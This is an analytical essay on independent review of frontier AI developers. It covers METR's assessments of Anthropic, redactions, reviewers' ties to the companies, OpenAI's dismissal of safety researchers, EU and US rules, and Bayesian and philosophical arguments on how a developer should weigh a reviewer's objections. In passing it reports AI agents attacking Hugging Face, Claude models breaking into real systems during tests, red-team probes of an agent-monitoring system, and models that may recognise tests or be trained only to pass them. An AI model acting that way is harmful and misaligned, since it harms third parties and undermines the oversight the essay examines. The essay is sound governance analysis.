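Anthropic now has less control over what METR publishes. Under the older terms, which still applied to the October review of misalignment risk, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto mainly affects reviews that are never published, so readers cannot tell from published reviews how a company treats unwelcome ones. Even an unused veto may lead reviewers to soften a draft before they send it.

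In the spring pilot, the four companies had partial control over what METR published. METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over the rest. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

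In the November assessment, Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

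This right of disclosure is useful because it at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. Without it, a company could delete worrying evidence and leave a review that reads as complete. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This reason deserves some weight, because if a review finds that AI is speeding up AI research, publishing exactly how would spread the problem. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction.

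On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee does not compete with Anthropic, so sharing the material with it could help competitors only if the material leaked, but White did not offer a confidential briefing.

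One remedy would be to let someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions, a role nobody has at present. A government institute with staff who hold security clearances could read the full text and certify that each redaction hides a real technical secret.

### Ties to the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had promised embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading, though some of the reasons given are much stronger than others.

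METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. This seems right as a description of accounting rules. It is harder to say how much these ties affect METR's verdicts. METR has criticised Anthropic's survey, tests and wording in detail, which a lenient friend would be unlikely to do. But it has never disputed the company's overall conclusion that risk was low, and people who trained in the same circles may share assumptions even if they aren't trying to be kind.

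Money is a weaker objection. METR accepts free tokens for using the developers' models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars while conceding that METR would never resell them. Gyges also notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR could survive without it. The donors' leverage is therefore probably small, although people who share a funder often share a view of the problem too.

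Gyges also says that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. A few skilled people can still find flaws that a large company has missed. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. But so few people cannot give much assurance that no other flaws remain, and a bank supervisor's job is closer to giving that assurance than to finding individual flaws.

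Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it is probably the most important. A reviewer that can be dismissed has a reason to save its own objections for the worst cases. That reason may be strongest for reviewers who care only about safety, since they would lose all their future influence if one blunt report got them dismissed.

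The November assessment, which came out seven weeks after the essay, is a weak test of METR's independence. METR published a finding that Anthropic's public wording had obscured, and the company did not prevent it. But White wrote that Anthropic "broadly" agrees with METR's conclusions. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR reaches a verdict that Anthropic's leaders think is wrong and that would mean giving up a release.

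METR has described its own role carefully. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and it called its work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. METR's role has grown a great deal since, but much of Gyges's complaint is about how Amodei described the arrangement.

METR has reviewed or tested models for several leading developers, so it does not rely on the goodwill of any one of them. But if METR consistently overlooks a kind of risk, all of those companies will get the same false reassurance.

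### Whether a finding binds anyone

None of METR's findings has obliged a developer to do anything. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have strengthened METR's position. According to thezvi, the trust was authorised to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, and thezvi would have wanted it to request one at least for the next report. METR did go on to review two sections, but no reviewer answered to anyone other than the executives whose judgement was under review. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so a reviewer it had commissioned could have reported a bad finding to people with the power to replace the directors who oversee the executives. The executives would also have found it harder to narrow the reviewer's questions.

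Weak terms reduce the value of a review at several steps, and the losses multiply. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the original internal judge made 20 false approvals. Suppose the reviewer sees the relevant evidence in 70% of these cases, recognises the danger in 60% of those, reports it plainly in 90% of those, and changes the decision in half of those. Each rate seems tolerable on its own, but together they mean that the reviewer stops only about four of the 20.

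| Terms of the review | False approvals stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Partial access, advisory | 3.8 |
| Full access, advisory | 5.4 |
| Partial access, veto | 7.6 |
| Full access, veto | 10.8 |

Full access alone saves 1.6 more cases and a veto alone saves 3.8, but the two together save 7.0, more than their sum, because a veto is more useful to a reviewer who has seen the evidence. The percentages behind these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The FAA had a veto but not the evidence when it certified the 737 MAX, while METR has had much of the evidence at Anthropic but no veto.

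### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when their formal terms are generous, outside reviewers depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and their contact with outsiders was part of the dispute.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused the three fired researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day.

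*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said its work required a high degree of trust, but did not say what the researchers had shared.

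Korbak says he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

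The public evidence isn't enough to settle this. A company that lets reviewers in still needs confidentiality rules, and someone can break them with good intentions during authorised work. But a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to discourage frank conversations with a reviewer. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by naming the rule and the kind of information involved, without revealing the information itself. It may have stayed silent because its case is weak, but legal caution or respect for the former employees' privacy could equally explain its silence.

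The effect on review is the same whoever is right. The three said they feared that talk about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. An employee who has read about the case and is unsure whether a fact is confidential will probably leave it out when speaking to METR. Neither the reviewer nor the executives who would have benefited from hearing the objection will know about it. A developer could prevent much of this with a short written list of subjects that staff may discuss with a named reviewer, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes within that list. This would also have helped OpenAI, because a clear rule makes a real breach easier to prove.

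### What law and pledges require

The most demanding text on outside evaluation is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to the company's own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searched early but could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

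The Code covers tests of the model but does not require an outsider to judge the developer's whole argument for going ahead, and the evaluators it provides for have no veto. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. European officials therefore have both of the powers that METR can only ask for, provided they have staff who can use them.

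American state law relies on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had not. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

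SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, which matters in the OpenAI case. An employee who tells METR about a danger therefore has weaker legal protection than one who tells the state, even if METR is working on site at the company's invitation.

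Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it says includes a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A partnership could mean anything from a week of tests to a permanent office in the company's headquarters, so the pledge's value will depend on the terms each developer negotiates.

### What reviewers should be for

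People who want stronger outside review disagree about what it should do first. Some want audits first. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will never be enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to private information so they can verify developers' claims and compare their practices with standards. They propose four levels of assurance, so that the public can tell a short inspection of one system from continuous checks designed to catch a company trying to deceive.

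In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a law requiring outside testing. He says Anthropic at first backed transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules modelled on the FAA's. Developers would have to submit models above a computing-power threshold to a qualified third party, which would test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

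| | METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | METR's automated R&D review, November 2026 | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Public agency, or private testers with government approval |
| Evidence | Internal risk report only | Internal data, documents and interviews | Mandatory tests of the model |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose this | No rule in Amodei's outline |
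| Power over a release | None | None | Government could block it |

For such a law to work well, the government would need to assign private testers to developers. If developers could choose among competing testers, the most lenient would win business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Officials would also need to form their own view of the evidence, or they would repeat the FAA's mistake. Amodei adds safeguards against political favouritism. An official who can block a model for safety reasons may be tempted to block it for other reasons, a risk that a voluntary reviewer does not pose.

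Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support current talk of auditing and verification. Developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. For instance, companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants reviewers to act more like scientists by thinking of ways a model might be dangerous, looking for evidence either way, and publishing as much of it as they can.

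Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Competing developers could learn about each other's practices in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from a faster launch, could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Readers would only have to trust that a reviewer is not lying, and could decide for themselves what the evidence means.

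Six weeks after Cotra wrote this, the organisation Cotra works for published the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. It falls well short of Cotra's standard, because readers cannot see the redacted evidence and judge it for themselves. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra offers as an example, came much closer. The subject may explain the difference. Investigators can describe how an AI agent broke into a server without explaining how to train a better model, but the evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research largely describes how to do that research. Evidence transparency will therefore be hardest to achieve for automated research, where Brundage and colleagues' argument for confidential access is strongest.

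Cotra's objection applies much more to some safety claims than to others. Nobody has a settled test for whether a model would try to escape human control, but an auditor could check this week whether a biology filter is switched on, whether the logs exist, and who can reach an unreleased model. Anthropic's eleven months without a filter on its contractor platforms was the kind of failure an auditor could check for. A government could sensibly make such checks compulsory now, with power to halt use of a model until it passes them, and leave the harder claims to the kind of open investigation that Cotra wants.

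### What review costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of outside review, and it grows as AI progress speeds up. METR published its review of the August risk report on 5 November, but the review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they improved as much in that time as they used to in seven months. If the company had been required to wait for the review, it would have lost that time to its competitors. It didn't have to wait, so newer models had probably overtaken the ones METR reviewed by the time the review came out. Reviewers who stay inside a company can shorten the delay because they don't have to relearn its systems each time, which is a better argument for embedding them than the comparison with bank supervisors.

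Every outside reviewer is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Fewer colleagues can then check those researchers' work, so METR's own work may get less internal review.

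Expertise is scarce, which makes the other problems harder to solve. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that access is of limited use unless evaluators are skilled and their tests repeatable, EconoTimes reports. Most people with the right skills come from the AI companies or the small community around them. A strict rule against social ties would exclude many of the people best able to find a flaw, while a loose one would admit reviewers who share the community's assumptions. Developers could pair someone who knows how models are trained with someone from aviation safety or accounting who has no friends in the field. Barrett and colleagues' best objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, after all, came from knowing how ordinary software fails.

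Testing can also do harm directly. A configuration error let Claude models break into real computer systems during Anthropic's own security tests, and each additional evaluator builds another test environment that it could misconfigure. In a first scan, METR found no sign that agents had attacked third parties during its evaluations.

Cutting off internet access, and checking that the cutoff works, would prevent most such accidents. It would also make the test less realistic, so a capable model may recognise it as a test more easily. The most informative tests, which remove safeguards and provide real tools, are also the most dangerous, and they will become more dangerous as models improve. Before running one, an evaluator could ask a second team to try to break out of the test environment.

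## How should a well-informed developer respond when an outside reviewer disagrees?

In an advisory review, the developer decides how much weight to give an objection. If it always overrules the reviewer, the review prevents no mistakes. If it always gives in, the reviewer in effect has a veto, which brings false rejections. To do better than either policy, the developer has to estimate how likely it is to be right when it and the reviewer disagree.

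### How far an objection should lower confidence

Suppose an internal team is justifiably 95% sure that a model is safe. Of 1,000 such models, 950 would be safe and 50 unsafe. An outside reviewer who objects to 10% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones would make 95 mistaken objections and 40 sound ones. The model would be safe in 95 of those 135 cases, so an objection from this reviewer should lower the team's confidence to about 70%. A less accurate reviewer, who objects to 30% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones, would make 285 mistaken objections and 25 sound ones. An objection from this reviewer should lower the team's confidence only to about 92%.

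The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of safety after an objection = odds before × (share of safe models the reviewer objects to ÷ share of unsafe models the reviewer objects to)

The team starts with odds of 19 to 1. An objection from the discerning reviewer divides those odds by 8, and one from the other reviewer divides them by about 1.7.

Even the discerning reviewer's objections are mistaken 70% of the time, but a 30% chance that a model is unsafe is often reason enough to stop. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the developer should release the model only when it is more than 91% sure that the model is safe. The discerning reviewer's objection should then stop the release, but the other reviewer's should not. If a false approval is 50 times as bad, the developer needs to be 98% sure, so the team's own 95%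 is not enough. The discerning reviewer's approval would raise its confidence to 98.8% and justify the release, while the other reviewer's would raise it only to 96.4%.

These objection rates must apply to models the team has already judged safe. If the overlap rate is 60%, the reviewer objects to only 40% of the unsafe models in that group, and an objection lowers the team's confidence to 83% instead of 70%.

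### Judging the critic without the disputed argument

To use this rule, the team needs an estimate of the reviewer's reliability. The team could easily reason in a circle by assuming the model is safe, inferring that the reviewer is wrong, and so giving the objection little weight. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle called Independence, which forbids this. When people assess a critic's opinion to decide whether to change their own, they should not rely on the reasoning behind their original view. In his example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither should be much more confident in their own answer than in their friend's, even though each has a calculation that implies the other is wrong.

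*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) proposes a similar rule, the equal weight view. Before thinking an issue through, people can estimate how likely they are to be right if an advisor disagrees with them. If the advisor then does disagree, that estimate should be their confidence in their own answer. It is 50% for an epistemic peer, someone they consider as good as themselves at judging the issue, but can be higher or lower for other advisors. The 70% in the example above is such an estimate.

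The circumstances of a disagreement can also justify discounting the other side's view. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner equally, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust the lower figure because implausible answers are usually wrong. A developer can likewise discount an objection from a reviewer who had only two days or who tested the wrong version of the model. The developer can confirm either fact without assuming that its own argument is correct.

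But Elga's view leaves developers a loophole. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and many related questions. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is usually wrong about the related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer. A developer could dismiss a reviewer in the same way, for example because the reviewer has always worried more about AI than the developer's staff have. Elga notes that on controversial issues, the people we count as peers tend to share our views. A developer that listens only to reviewers it considers peers may therefore be listening to those most likely to share its mistakes.

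Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose a team and an equally competent reviewer read the same test results, which strongly support safety, but only the team interprets them correctly. Under the equal weight view, both should move equally far towards the middle. Kelly argues that the results themselves are still evidence, so the team can reasonably stay closer to its first opinion. But he thinks the team should still give the reviewer's opinion some weight, because even people who have read the evidence correctly can't be certain that they have.

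Kelly gives a second case against splitting the difference. Two peers are 70% and 90% confident of something, but their evidence supports only 20%. If they settle on 80%, they are still far too confident. Christensen replies that his view covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, and doesn't excuse misreading the rest.

Philosophers still disagree about this, and *More hope for conciliationism* is one of the more recent defences of the view that people should move towards their critics. Kelly's position is hard for a developer to apply, because a team that has misread the evidence may feel just as sure as one that has read it correctly. Christensen compares this to a drug trial in which a volunteer may have taken a pill that distorts algebraic reasoning unnoticed. The volunteer should doubt their own algebra, however clear it seems.

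A developer can still follow part of each side's advice. Before a review starts, it can write down how often it expects the reviewer to object to safe models and to unsafe ones, which makes it harder to lower its opinion of the reviewer after an unwelcome verdict. After an objection, it can re-examine the evidence, as Kelly would want. If it finds a new fact, its confidence can rise again, but repeating its original argument should not raise it.

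### When several reviewers agree

A second reviewer's objection is new evidence only if that reviewer is more likely to agree with the first reviewer when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman (2001) shows this with Bayes' rule in *Experts*. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so an outsider who learns that a thousand of them agree has no more evidence than the guru's own opinion. The same is true of less devoted followers if they are just as likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong.

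In the example, the discerning reviewer's objection lowered the team's confidence to 70%. Suppose a second reviewer reads the first one's report and endorses 80% of its objections, whether the model is safe or not. That reviewer's endorsement should leave confidence at 70%. If the second reviewer instead runs separate tests, has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, a second objection should lower confidence to 23%.

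Reviewers don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count. Goldman allows that an expert's agreement can count if they hear another's reasons, look for flaws the other had not considered, and find none that holds up. So a second reviewer could start from the first one's report, as long as they seriously try to refute it. Barnett suggests asking whether the agreement was predictable. If anyone could have been certain beforehand that two experts would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one expert's opinion.

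*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose the guru carefully may be an exception, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But this matters less to a developer that already knows the first reviewer's record.

Shared training can also make experts agree. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction about language that most Harvard-trained ones rejected. Cohen didn't think this was a coincidence. If three reviewers learned to evaluate models in the same small community, a developer should give their agreement less weight than agreement among three reviewers who trained separately, whether they approve or object.

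A reviewer's interests affect the weight of an approval and an objection differently. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, but the gap is large. Suppose a reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill objects to only 1% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. If the team is 95% confident that a model is safe, this reviewer's approval should raise that confidence only to 96%, but an objection should lower it to 39%. A developer should therefore be especially worried when such a reviewer objects.

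### A false conclusion or an unsupported one

A reviewer may think that a model is unsafe, or only that the developer has not shown it to be safe. Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues all judge the proof unsound. They think the conjecture is still an open question. The mathematician should become less confident, but has no new reason to think the conjecture is false.

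An objection to a developer's argument likewise moves the developer's confidence back towards what it would have been without the argument. The stronger the other evidence, the smaller the drop. Suppose a team is 95% sure that a model is safe but would be only 60% sure without its main argument. After an objection, the team thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is worthless. Its confidence should fall to about 70% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95%), the same drop as when the discerning reviewer objected to the conclusion. If other evidence would have left the team 94% sure anyway, its confidence should barely change. This is how METR could reject Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026 and still agree that the risk was very low.

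If a reviewer has found a specific way for the model to cause harm, the developer should hold the release until it has fixed the problem or shown that the reviewer is mistaken. If the reviewer has instead shown that the developer's argument for safety is weak, the developer should look for better evidence, and perhaps restrict the model's use in the meantime. In the case where confidence falls to 70%, the model is still probably safe, so refusing to ever release it would probably be a mistake, but a considerable delay would be justified for a test that could settle the question.

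Reviewers can help by making clear whether they object to the completeness of the evidence or to the quality of the reasoning. METR (2025) assessed these separately when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report. It found few areas where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion of the conclusions. A developer that receives such a review knows that it needs to repair its reasoning more than it needs to run further tests.

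If the company's rules require a sound argument for safety before release, a reviewer's finding that the argument fails is enough reason to withhold approval, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Developers will be tempted to treat this weaker objection as paperwork, especially when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion. The developer can still make a new argument from the other evidence, but it should do so and show it to the reviewer before the release.

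### Can a better developer ignore its reviewers?

In principle, better judgement can justify overruling a reviewer. Suppose training and better tests make a team justifiably 99.5% sure that a model is safe. The discerning reviewer's objection then lowers that confidence only to 96%. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the developer should go ahead. But if the team feels 99.5% sure and such teams are right only 95% of the time, its confidence after the objection should still be 70%, and the developer should stop. The developer therefore needs to know whether its judgement has really improved.

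People are poor at noticing their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave themselves a mean of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated their own character as better than the average student's at the university. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, 63% of the 79 still said their ratings had been accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

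Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a developer's position. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student told they had done well considered the test more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs thought that getting a good or bad score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own. A developer whose model has just passed a safety test has a similar reason to believe in the test, and its staff may not notice the influence.

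The size of this blind spot is uncertain. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people in total, but concluded that it may come partly from how researchers ask the question. Participants read that people in general show a bias, which gives them reason to attribute it to the average person but not necessarily to themselves. The experiment with pairs is less open to this criticism because each student judged a particular partner's answers.

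Being good at making decisions doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. Scopelliti et al. (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, found no correlation between the size of people's blind spot and their general decision-making competence. They also asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects from pictures, then revise each guess after seeing what they believed was another participant's. On average, people with a large blind spot moved 16% of the way towards the other guess, and people with a small one moved 22%. If the two guesses were equally accurate, moving halfway would have been best, so both groups moved too little.

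Training may help with this too. Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment covered three biases, including the bias blind spot, and training reduced bias overall. But according to Carnegie Mellon University, Scopelliti's team found that people with a large blind spot learned the least from such training. The people who most need the training may therefore become more confident without improving much.

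### Checking that judgement has improved

A developer cannot show that it is the better judge by counting the disputes it thinks it has won. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree, that person will eventually become almost certain of having the better record. Elga calls this absurd, because neither has learned who won any of the races. It would be just as absurd if that person really were the better judge. A developer makes the same mistake if it overrules its reviewer 20 times and assumes it was right in about 14 of those cases.

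The developer might reply that it doesn't need a better record because it knows more than the reviewer. Elga also discusses this situation. He imagines that a weather forecaster he trusts gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her forecast or ignore her.

A developer can often find out whether an objection comes from missing information by giving the reviewer that information and asking again. Suppose the discerning reviewer then withdraws half of the mistaken objections and a tenth of the sound ones. If the reviewer maintains an objection, the team's confidence should fall from 70% before sharing the information to 57%. If the reviewer withdraws it, the team's confidence should return to 92%. A developer that can't share the information may be right to give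 the reviewer little weight, but only if the missing facts bear on the objection. Knowing more about how a model was trained, for example, does not help answer a reviewer who has found a way round its safeguards.

A scored record of predictions could show whether the developer deserves more trust than its reviewers. Goldman considers past records perhaps the best evidence a layperson can have about experts, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will later be easy for anyone to check. For example, few people can work out whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it does.

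If a developer's staff already forecast the results of upcoming tests, a reviewer who disagrees with them could forecast the same results. For example, the developer might forecast a 5% chance that outside testers will get past a safeguard within 60 days, and the reviewer might forecast 40%. If the testers succeed, the developer's Brier score is 1.81 and the reviewer's is 0.72, where lower is better. If they fail, the developer's score is 0.005 and the reviewer's is 0.32.

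A useful record would take time to build. If the developer's forecast is better in 70% of such disputes, it would need about 50 disputes to have a good chance of showing that this isn't luck. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's risk reports are due every three to six months and should include reviews of past decisions. If each report settled ten disputed predictions, reaching 50 would take 15 to 30 months, and by then the models and many of the staff would have changed.

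Someone outside the company should also choose the questions and keep the scores. Staff who picked their own questions could choose ones they found easy, perhaps without realising it. Pronin and colleagues found that people did not think they were less prone than others to procrastinate or to underestimate how long a task would take, which are failings people eventually notice. Public scores could make errors of judgement just as hard to overlook. Keeping score would take much less access and expertise than a full review.

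A developer's good track record would justify overruling reviewers on the kinds of questions it covers, such as how long a safeguard will hold, but it would be a much weaker reason to overrule them on whether a model might cause a catastrophe.
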